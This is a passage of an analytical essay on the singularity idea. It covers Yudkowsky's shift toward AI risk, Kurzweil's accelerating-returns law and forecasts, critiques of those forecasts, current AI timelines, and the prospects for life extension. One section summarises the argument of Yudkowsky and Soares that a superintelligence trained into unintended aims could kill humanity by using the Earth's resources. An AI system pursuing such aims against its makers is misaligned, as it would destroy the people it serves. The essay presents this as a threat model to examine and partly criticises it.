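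Yudkowsky had tried to prevent this by making action part of the definition, though he admitted that for now it might consist "simply of waiting for something to do". *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring the event about, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They at first meant the Institute to build a superhuman AI itself. More's worry therefore doesn't fit the people who took the idea most seriously, because they were in a hurry. Yudkowsky soon decided that haste was the greater danger.

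### From hurrying to fear

Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated whether a superhuman mind would benefit the world as a separate question from how to build one, and proposed a design for a benevolent machine. When he revised the *Principles* that April, he recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether such ethics would look anything like kindness or love.

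The 1996 argument was mistaken because a mind can notice that nothing justifies its deepest goal and still pursue it, much as people still enjoy food after learning why evolution made them enjoy it. Even if there are moral facts, a mind could know them all without caring about them. Bostrom had said most of this in 1998, when he wrote that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. Yudkowsky had also seen the possibility that year. He wrote that if morality was not a matter of truth, he could be "suicidally wrong", although immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. In essays from 2008, he called his earlier confidence a mistake that could have killed everyone.

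By 2007 Yudkowsky also wanted to separate his own view from other people's, and in the essay where he complained of "Singularity paste" he assigned each of the three claims to a school. He assigned accelerating change to Kurzweil's school, whose strong claim is that progress is smooth enough to date new technologies in advance, and unpredictability to Vinge's, whose strong claim is that the unpredictability is absolute. He put himself with Good in the school of the intelligence explosion, whose strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. He also complained about a "dreaded fourth meaning", which was that some crazy nerds expect something huge to happen.

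The schools are useful for sorting arguments, but people don't always fit into just one. Vinge expected an intelligence explosion too, and based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware. Kurzweil disagreed with Vinge's strong claim. In an outline of his book that Molloy (2001) copied to the Extropians' list, he said that people can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. But ignoring the differences between the schools leads to worse confusion. A journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 had mistaken him for a disciple of Kurzweil and admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview "didn't go well".

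The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the title would come true if anyone built a superintelligence using anything like current methods. Engineers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals, which can leave it with aims nobody intended. They compare this to evolution, which "trained" people to have children but didn't stop them from inventing contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with strange aims would understand what its makers wanted but have no reason to care. It could kill people without hating them, by using the Earth's matter and energy for something else. Its makers would get only one attempt, because if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

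This argument revives Bostrom's park-bench example and explains how somebody might build such a machine by accident. It also supports the critics' position in the 1998 debate. Yudkowsky once thought it futile to discuss life after the singularity, but he now predicts that no humans will survive it. He doesn't claim to know what goal the machine will have or how it will win, only that almost any goal would be incompatible with human survival. The comparison with evolution is the weakest step, because engineers, unlike evolution, can inspect their products and stop to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that corrections which work on weak systems may fail the first time they matter. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty in the title.

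They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt, with international monitoring of the most powerful chips. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban. The best evidence against him is that rival states have signed arms-control treaties and sometimes kept them, though missiles are much easier to track than improvements in software.

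## Kurzweil's 2005 book and the law of accelerating returns

While the Extropians argued about whether anyone could predict what would follow the singularity, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was drawing graphs of trends that continued past it. Kurzweil had made his name in the 1970s with a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people, and went on to build music synthesisers and speech-recognition software. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, his interest in rates of technological change grew out of this work. Inventions often fail because they come at the wrong time, and an inventor who knows how cheap computers will be in three years can start designing for them now.

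*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) turned Kurzweil's trend lines into a general theory of history. Four years later he expanded the essay into a 672-page book, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for Wired ten years earlier, wrote that Kurzweil had gathered the scattered parts of the idea into one volume and "nailed" it "on our front door". In the same comment, which appears in Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*, Kelly compared the book to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* as a work that fans and foes alike would have to start from. The comparison is not entirely flattering, since the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s did not come on anything like the scale he expected.

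The book took the singularity well beyond science-fiction readers and mailing lists. In 2008 Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, which ran courses for executives and entrepreneurs. Time magazine put his date of 2045 on its cover in February 2011, and Google hired him in 2012. He also made the movement much easier to join, because he dropped Yudkowsky's requirement that Singularitarians work for the singularity and asked only that they understand it and have thought about what it means for their own lives.

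### How the law works

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each stage provides the tools for the next. DNA let living things keep a record of successful experiments, brains let animals learn within a lifetime, and people used their brains and thumbs to invent technology. Engineers now use computers to design faster computers. Kurzweil adds that a technology attracts more money as it becomes more useful, which increases the rate of growth itself.

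Kurzweil knows that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the technology reaches its limits. But he argues that another technology then replaces it. His best evidence is a graph of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000.

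Kurzweil offers a simple model of this. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and speeds up the work, the equation becomes dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W. The solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially:

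W = W₀ exp[(c/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is enormous for large t but finite at every date. In the book's appendix, Kurzweil points out that W would reach infinity if dW/dt = W², but he rejects that equation because matter and energy are limited.

The model assumes that a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge. If each advance instead required effort proportional to existing knowledge, the first equation would become dW/dt = c, and knowledge would grow at a constant rate. The feedback between tools and progress, though real, therefore does not by itself make progress exponential.

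### Speed and merger

Vinge defined the singularity as the creation of minds greater than human ones, with rapid change as a consequence. The first chapter of Kurzweil's book, available as Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), instead defines it by the speed and depth of the change, regardless of who or what causes it. Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence in 2029 but places the singularity in 2045. By Vinge's definition, it would come soon after 2029.

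Kurzweil's account can accommodate the delay because, unlike Good, he expects people to merge with the machines rather than be left behind. Tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect people to artificial intelligence, and the artificial part of their minds would keep doubling in power until it did most of the thinking. He insists that the result would still be a human civilisation, and that future machines will be human "even if they are not biological". This comforting picture depends on brain implants improving as fast as the machines do. A new implant needs surgery and years of medical trials, whereas a computer can use a new chip as soon as somebody installs it.

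He also denies any break in the curve. Growth would look vertical to a person without implants, but the rates would stay finite, and enhanced people would keep up. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil calls "singularity" a metaphor for our present inability to understand so great a change. In the 1980s he found it difficult to see past the arrival of such machines, but by 2001 he thought that people could say something useful about life afterward, and much of the 2005 book does so in detail. Kurzweil therefore gives up both features that made "singularity" an apt word, the infinite value and the impenetrable horizon.

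### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

The 2029 date appeared in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 2005 book uses 10^16, which his graph shows a supercomputer reaching by about 2010 and a $1,000 computer by about 2023. He allowed some extra years for the software, which he expected to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

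The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but if computing power doubles every year, an error that large would delay the date by only ten years.

The 2045 date depends on a different threshold, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* explains. Kurzweil predicts that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second. The world will be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new computers will provide 10^26 calculations per second. This is roughly the capacity of all living human brains (10 billion of them, at 10^16 each), but Kurzweil does not consider it a profound enough change to count as the singularity. He reserves that term for the mid-2040s, when $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second and the machine intelligence created in a single year will be a billion times more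 powerful than all human intelligence today.

AI Impacts questions why the threshold should be a billion, since doubling the world's total intelligence every year in the early 2030s would surely be disruptive enough. Kurzweil also counts the computers made each year instead of all those in use, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years. More seriously, he argues that software will improve quickly but doesn't measure whether it will improve quickly enough. His book gives slightly different dates for when $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, the mid-2040s in the main text and 2049 in the appendix.

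The date also requires computers to improve much faster than they have. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about thirteen years takes 30 doublings, or one every five months. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. That is only 13 or 14 doublings in 18 years, or one every sixteen months, which is the figure he now gives. Doubling every year would have produced a factor of about 260,000. So the rate of growth has slowed since 2005, whereas the double exponential required it to rise.

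At one doubling every sixteen months, the 30 doublings would take 40 years and the singularity would move to the early 2070s. Kurzweil also gives a higher starting figure for specialised chips, which would bring the date forward to about 2059. On the main figure, greater spending could not keep the date at 2045, because computing power would fall short by a factor of about a million and the budget is already $1 trillion.

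In his 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date but describes what will happen differently. He now says that people will have extended their own minds "many millions-fold" by then. This threshold is much vaguer than the one in his 2005 book, and the introduction to the 2024 book does not derive the date from it.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He bases this on the rate of progress doubling every decade. If the rate grows continuously, the total for the century is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years.

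There is a simple way to get his figure. If each decade counts as if the whole of it had gone at the speed reached at its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. The same method reproduces two of his other claims:

| Period | Kurzweil's figure | Continuous growth | Each decade at its closing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century | 20 years (25 in the 2001 essay) | 14 years | 20 years |
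| 2000 to 2025 | 100 years | 67 years | 100 years |
| Twenty-first century | about 20,000 years | 14,800 years | 20,460 years |

Kurzweil doesn't say he counted this way, so it remains a guess. The notes to the 2005 book instead use a doubling time of about nine years and eleven doublings in the century. Continuous growth would then give about 27,000 years, which still fits his phrase "on the order of twenty thousand". The difference between these totals hardly affects his argument, which depends much more on where the doubling time comes from.

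In his notes, Kurzweil measures the speed of progress by how long a quarter of Americans took to adopt a new communications technology. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. Between the mobile phone and the Web, the adoption time fell by 7.4 per cent a year, and Kurzweil applies this rate to the whole of the next century. Between radio and the Web, it fell by an average of 1.6 per cent a year. At that rate, the speed of progress would double about every 44 years, and the twenty-first century would bring roughly 240 years of progress. Kurzweil would reply that the decline is getting faster, so the latest figure is the best guide. But that figure comes from a single pair of inventions, and the Web spread quickly partly because people already had telephone lines and computers.

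"A year of progress" is therefore hard to define. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, takes it to mean some advance in human knowledge or well-being. If that doubles every decade, people made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in all earlier history, which the post considers absurd. The objection is slightly unfair, because Kurzweil thinks the doubling time used to be longer, which gives earlier centuries a larger share. But it does show that no ordinary measure of human progress behaves as he describes. Computing power per dollar doubled every year or so, American income per head doubled about every 35 years, and the time it takes to fly across the Atlantic has hardly changed since the 1960s. Each of these measures would give a different number of years of progress for the century.

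Some critics have exaggerated Kurzweil's claim. He writes that the world would repeat the twentieth century's progress in fourteen years and then again in seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess keeps halving the interval, and after fifteen steps reaches a century's change in about eight hours. But repeated halving is hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite in 2028. If the rate merely doubles every decade, the fifteenth repetition takes about eleven months and happens in the 2040s. That is still hard to believe, but it isn't absurd in the way Bess means.

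### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil plots the major events in the history of life and technology to show that acceleration is much older than computers. The horizontal axis gives how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis gives the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the first life and complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

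A list of events can produce this line even if nothing has sped up. If someone picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten, the gaps are 900,000 years, 90,000 years, 9,000 years and so on, which lie on a straight line. Almost everyone describes recent times in more detail, and that habit is enough to produce the pattern. A monk writing in the year 1000 could have made a similar chart, with the gaps shrinking towards his own lifetime. The gap after a recent event also has to be short, because the next event on the list cannot come later than the present.

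On the Washington Monthly's website, Kevin Drum (2005) agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, but noticed that "Countdown to Singularity", the most striking chart in the book's first chapter, stopped about 30 years before the book came out. He jokingly extended the line to the previous month, where it showed world-changing inventions arriving about once a week. Kurzweil replied that extending a chart with a logarithmic time axis is invalid, and that this one shows only that change has accelerated in the past. He is right about the mathematics, but his answer means that the chart can't be used to predict when the singularity will happen.

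Kurzweil anticipates the complaint that he chose the events to suit himself. He plots fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and gets a thicker line with the same slope. This answers the complaint but doesn't address a bias towards recent events, since the lists all come from people living at about the same time. The lists are also less independent than they look. Two of the fifteen are credited to the physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected the others and combined their 203 events into 28 "canonical milestones". Three of the others cover only the evolution of humans and their close relatives.

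History has still accelerated. Any reasonable list would include more inventions from the last 10,000 years than from the previous million. But the chart can't separate this real acceleration from the effects of memory, so it can't measure the rate of acceleration. Kurzweil's graph of calculating machines is much better evidence, because calculations per second per dollar mean the same thing in 1910 and 2000, but it covers only computing. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that he cherry-picked his examples, and a commenter there cites transport as a field where decades of rapid progress were followed by decades of stagnation.

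### Ceilings and harder problems

Modis rejected Kurzweil's use of his data. He had studied the same acceleration, and the BBC had found even his work too speculative for a television programme. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that every exponential in nature is the beginning of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, X = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling. Early on, it is almost identical to an exponential. By the time the two differ by 15 per cent, the logistic has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling, leaving only about a sevenfold increase. From examples such as American oil production, Modis concludes that a trend which has begun to affect society seriously will grow by at most another factor of fourteen.

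Kurzweil answers that a new S-curve starts where the old one ends. Modis replies that a series of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, and he adds in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that slow periods separate the smaller curves. He also notes that the exponential trend in his milestones would require more of them in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. That year has now passed, and even with the developments in AI, few people would claim that it contained more turning points than the century of antibiotics, nuclear energy, the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure.

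Modis was much less successful at predicting where the ceilings were. He expected Internet use outside the United States and Europe to level off at 33 per cent of the population for some time, but by 2024 about two-thirds of the whole world was online. He also thought that the number of transistors on a processor would grow by a factor of less than eight, and cited an Intel chip due in 2012 as a sign of the slowdown. That chip had 3.1 billion transistors. In 2024 Nvidia announced a processor, made of two joined chips, with 208 billion. Modis is right that exponential growth must end, and Kurzweil agrees, but they disagree about when. The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about the timing. Kurzweil bases his limit on physics, and it is a long way off. He estimates that a one-kilogram computer could eventually perform at least 10^42 calculations per second.

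In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for MIT Technology Review. They argued that faster hardware would not bring about the singularity without software as clever as a person, and that writing such software requires a deep scientific understanding of the mind. In their view, this understanding does not grow exponentially, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more complicated it turns out to be. They called this the "complexity brake". They added that Kurzweil's law was not a law of nature and might stop holding.

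Kurzweil answered within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He compared technology to a gas, whose pressure is predictable although the path of each molecule is not. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks. The genome that specifies it contains only about 50 million bytes of information once repetitions are removed, so he concluded that the brain must repeat the same basic patterns many times. This is a good reason to think the brain's design has a short description, but a short description can still be very hard to work out. A genome also needs a cell, a body and years of experience to produce a working brain.

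AI advanced by a route that made much of this argument irrelevant. Engineers built large neural networks and trained them on huge amounts of text, without first understanding how the brain works. Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that such understanding had to come first, and Kurzweil was wrong to expect brain scanning to supply the software. But in his 2001 essay he also mentioned a route that fairly describes what happened, though he considered it less promising than copying the brain. He suggested that computers would learn to read by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

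Economists have since measured something like the complexity brake. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compared the growth of various technologies with the number of people researching them. Chip density kept doubling on schedule, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper found the same pattern in crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole, where each researcher's contribution to growth halved about every 13 years.

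This is a particular problem for Kurzweil's equations. He includes the growing resources devoted to computing and says they should make the exponential steeper. In Bloom's data, rapidly growing resources were needed just to keep it from flattening. The past trend therefore depended heavily on a growing workforce, which cannot grow forever. Machines that do research could remove this limit, because companies can build more of them. But future progress would then depend on how well those machines did research, as Good and Vinge thought, and extending a twentieth-century curve would be a poor way to predict it.

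### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's predictions are unusually easy to check because he made many and dated them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he described the world of 2009 at length. *Ray Kurzweil in 2006* (2018) reports an early tally in which 102 of 108 predictions were rated correct or "essentially correct", meaning likely to come true within a few years. In October 2010 Kurzweil published a longer assessment of 147 predictions. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, making 86 per cent entirely or essentially correct.

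Other people have been harsher. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers judge the same set of predictions, and reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that they rated about as many wrong as right. When he did the same for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, they judged more than half to be outright false. IEEE Spectrum had complained in 2010 that Kurzweil's predictions left him too many loopholes. The gap between 86 per cent and about half suggests that the complaint is fair, since both scores cover largely the same statements about the same year.

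Kurzweil's most accurate predictions are about hardware. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10^16 calculations per second by 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also notices exponential trends that other people miss. In 1990 sceptics pointed out that a year's work had decoded only one ten-thousandth of the human genome. But if output doubled every year, the job would take 14 years, and the project finished in 2003.

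Kurzweil's predictions go wrong when progress depends on human bodies or habits. *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that by 2010 computers would have disappeared as separate objects, with screens built into glasses and electronics woven into clothes. It also said that productivity was beginning an "explosive phase", but American productivity growth slowed for most of the next fifteen years. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within 50 years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten. Researchers had already changed a gene in mice, but this was still far from a treatment for people. More than twenty years later, there are very effective weight-loss drugs, but they work mainly by making people want to eat less.

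### The 2029 date in late 2026

In 2005 most experts thought 2029 was much too early a date for human-level AI. In 2026 it looks about right, and some well-informed people think it is too late. *"It's Soon"* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities in two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, before 2028 (Digg, November 2026, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*). The leaders of AI companies have an interest in making such predictions. But in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that these leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while independent experts and professional forecasters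 had expected too little progress.

In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with Kurzweil betting that it would. A language model has already passed a weaker version of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, and the participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. The rules of the bet are much stricter. Three judges interview the computer and three human volunteers for two hours each. The computer must fool at least two of the judges, and the judges must also rank it as no less human than at least two of the volunteers. Kurzweil notes in the 2024 book that a computer would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because no person can solve any mathematical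 problem instantly. Companies have little reason to build a machine that pretends to be slower than it is, so Kurzweil could lose the bet even if he is right about AI.

If Kurzweil is right about 2029, he deserves a lot of credit for keeping to that date through two decades when most people in the field thought it foolish. His success would be weaker evidence for the law of accelerating returns, because computing power per dollar grew more slowly than he expected and the software came mostly from a source he had thought second best. Companies made up the difference by spending far more than the $1,000 on which he based his dates. His judgment that enough cheap computing would make intelligent machines possible sooner than people thought has held up much better than his equations.

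Recent data suggest that progress may also no longer be smooth. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, November 2026), from an organization that evaluates AI systems, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The usual rules of thumb predict a slowdown. AI speeding up AI research might produce such an acceleration, but the figures come from a single company and less than a year of data, and a few good ideas could also explain them. Kurzweil's theory allows for acceleration, but along curves that stay smooth while the underlying technologies change. A sevenfold change within months fits Good's intelligence explosion rather better.

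### The gentle singularity

The heads of AI companies mostly use the word "singularity" in Kurzweil's sense. Sam Altman published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, a year before he said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived. He begins by writing that "we are past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. But he describes a world that has changed little so far, in which robots are not yet walking the streets, most people don't spend all day talking to AI, and people still die of disease. He expects AI systems that find new insights in 2026 and robots that do useful work in 2027, and thinks that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

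Altman's account of the curve closely resembles the one in *The Singularity Is Near*. He writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". He says that the singularity happens bit by bit and that "the merge happens slowly", which is Kurzweil's union of people and machines. He also describes tools that help scientists build better tools, and calls this an early form of machines improving themselves. He resembles Vinge only in his imagery, such as the "event horizon" and the "takeoff". Vinge thought nobody could see past the horizon, but Altman offers a timetable for what lies beyond it.

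This version suits a company that sells AI, because customers can plan for smooth change and governments have no particular moment at which to step in. It may also be true of the years so far, in which each new model has soon come to seem ordinary. But Altman also says that if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress will obviously be quite different. This is Vinge's argument, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's smooth curve and gives no reason to expect a gentle result.

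Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the word is too strong and avoids it for his own predictions. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he uses "the Singularity" for the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, which he rejects because experiments, machinery and human institutions all take time. He predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That is faster than the rate Kurzweil called the road to the singularity, for which he predicted a century's progress in 25 years.

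## Kurzweil on death, copied minds and God

Kurzweil was 57 when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, and he would be 97 in 2045, the date he predicted for the singularity. He had to live that long to benefit from it, so much of the book concerns his plan for staying alive. The plan led him to ask whether a copy of him would still be him, and what minds might become if nobody had to die.

### Three bridges

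Kurzweil's father, the conductor and composer Fredric Kurzweil, died of heart disease in 1970, aged 58, when Ray was 22. Ray had inherited a tendency to heart disease, and in his thirties he developed type 2 diabetes. When the usual treatment made the diabetes worse, he read the medical literature, designed his own programme and, by his account, got rid of every sign of the disease. He came to see ageing, too, as an engineering problem.

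In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman set out a plan with three stages, which they call bridges. The first uses today's medicine, diet and supplements to keep people healthy until biotechnology matures. Biotechnology, the second bridge, would change people's genes and grow young tissue from their own skin cells. The third is nanotechnology, in which robots the size of blood cells would repair the body from the inside and eventually replace much of it. The first two bridges only need to keep people alive until the next one is ready, so the plan doesn't require an immediate cure for ageing.

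Kurzweil followed the first stage strictly. In 2005 he was taking 250 supplements a day and having about six intravenous treatments a week. Tests at Grossman's clinic gave him a biological age of 40 when he was 56, and he concluded that he had hardly aged in sixteen years. This is weak evidence. The tests measured things like reaction time, memory and lung capacity, and Kurzweil admits that scientists had no agreed way to convert such scores into an age. The clinic also belonged to his co-author. He is now 78, but most American men who were 56 when he was are also still alive.

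By Kurzweil's own dates, the second bridge should be open by now. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, and in his essay *Reinventing humanity* he expected the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. He also relied on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who compares the body to a house that will stand as long as somebody keeps repairing it. De Grey thought scientists would convincingly rejuvenate old mice within ten years, and Kurzweil expected human treatments five to ten years after that, by about 2025. Biotechnology has since produced messenger RNA vaccines and the first approved gene-editing treatment. But nobody has shown that any treatment makes people younger, and rapamycin, one of the best-tested drugs in mice, lengthens the lives of mice by roughly 10 to 25 per cent.

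In the book's first chapter, Kurzweil writes that people will be able to "live as long as we want", which he says is subtly different from living for ever. One reason for caution is that people who never aged or fell ill could still die by accident, suicide or murder. These kill roughly one American in 1,200 each year, so at that rate such people would live about 1,200 years on average. To guard against this, Kurzweil proposes storing the pattern of the brain as a "mind file" and backing it up regularly.

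Kurzweil owns several hundred boxes of his own records. He has found that the paper is easy to read, but the computer disks are nearly useless because the machines that read them are gone. He concluded that information survives only as long as somebody cares enough to keep moving it to new equipment. The same would be true of a person stored as a file. Kurzweil says this puts our lifespans in our own hands, but a stored person would also depend on other people to keep the computers running.

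### Longevity escape velocity

The plan works only if medicine reaches longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds at least one year of remaining life for every year that passes. In a TED talk in April 2024, Kurzweil estimated that people already got back about four months for each year they lived, and that diligent people would get back a full year by 2029. Two months later he told the Guardian that escape velocity would come in the early 2030s.

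Four months a year is a third of the gain that escape velocity requires. It is close to the average for the twentieth century, when life expectancy at birth in rich countries rose by about 30 years, according to *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, by the demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024). But much of that rise came from saving children, which doesn't help somebody who is already 65. A 65-year-old American could expect about 12 more years in 1900 and about 19.5 in 2023, a gain of roughly three weeks per year. That is about a sixteenth of what escape velocity requires.

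Death rates show the size of the task more exactly. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's risk of dying rises exponentially with age, and in rich countries today it doubles about every eight years. If A is a constant, the risk at age x is roughly A·2^(x/8). Suppose medicine cuts the death rate at every age by the same proportion each year. To cancel the effect of growing older, it has to multiply the rates by 2^(−1/8), or about 0.917, every year. A person aged x would then face this risk t years later:

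A·2^((x+t)/8) × 2^(−t/8) = A·2^(x/8)

Longevity escape velocity requires death rates to fall by about 8 per cent a year for as long as people want to go on living. Between 2000 and 2019, the American death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, fell by about 1 per cent a year.

The same rule casts doubt on some figures that Kurzweil takes from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. Freitas estimates how long people would live if medicine eliminated a given share of the conditions it could in principle prevent. The last column below starts from an American life expectancy of 79 and assumes that the risk of death falls by the same share at every age but still doubles every eight years.

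| Share eliminated | Freitas's life expectancy | If risk still doubles every eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | over 150 years | about 87 years |
| 90 per cent | over 500 years | about 106 years |
| 99 per cent | over 1,000 years | about 132 years |

Freitas's numbers make sense only if the remaining risk of death stops rising with age. Curing diseases one by one would not stop that rise unless ageing itself were one of the diseases cured.

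Escape velocity would not make anyone immortal, either. If medicine held a 65-year-old's risk of dying at 1.5 per cent a year, people in this position would live another 67 years on average, but half of them would be dead within 46. To live much longer, they would need medicine to keep reducing the risk.

Olshansky and colleagues tested whether the twentieth century's rapid gains in life expectancy were continuing. They used death records from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, including Japan, Switzerland and Australia. They counted a rise of 0.3 years per year as "radical", though this is less than a third of what escape velocity would need. They found that the gains had generally slowed. The ageing researcher William Mair explains in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper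 limits—for now* (2024) that average life expectancy had gone up but maximum lifespan had not.

This can happen when deaths fall within a narrower range of ages. If four people die at 60, 70, 80 and 90, their average age at death is 75. If they die at 78, 82, 86 and 90, it is 84, though the oldest lives no longer. The physician Peter Attia sees this narrowing as a sign that people are approaching a fixed biological limit. sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* reports that Olshansky and colleagues conclude from the same data that at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100. In TIME, Olshansky explains that clean water, vaccines and surgery have already done most of what they can to lengthen life.

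These figures describe whole populations in particular years. A 2025 study in PNAS by the demographers José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas instead followed people by year of birth. It covered 23 rich countries and used six methods to forecast the deaths of those still alive. For people born between 1900 and 1938, average lifespan rose by about 0.46 years with each year of birth. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the gain was 37 to 52 per cent smaller, depending on the method, and no group reached an average of 100. The main reason was that deaths in early childhood had already become rare. The slowdown is hard to dispute because most of the records for those early ages are already complete.

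Both studies count against Kurzweil's 2005 statement that life expectancy was growing steadily and would soon accelerate, but they can't show that nobody will ever slow ageing. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, on a website for longevity enthusiasts, Olshansky concluded that radical life extension is all but impossible this century. But he makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing itself, which are what Kurzweil predicts. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that the old trends come from medicine that treated the symptoms of ageing, so they are a poor guide to what medicine aimed at its causes could do. This is a fair reply that keeps the possibility open, but it gives no reason to expect success by the early 2030s.

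That date depends on artificial intelligence, which Kurzweil expects to search through enormous numbers of possible treatments and test them on simulated bodies. Dario Amodei, in his essay on powerful AI, suggests that a compressed century of biology might double the human lifespan to 150, and notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century too. But that doubling can't happen again in the same way, because even if no American died before 65, life expectancy would rise only from about 78 to about 84.

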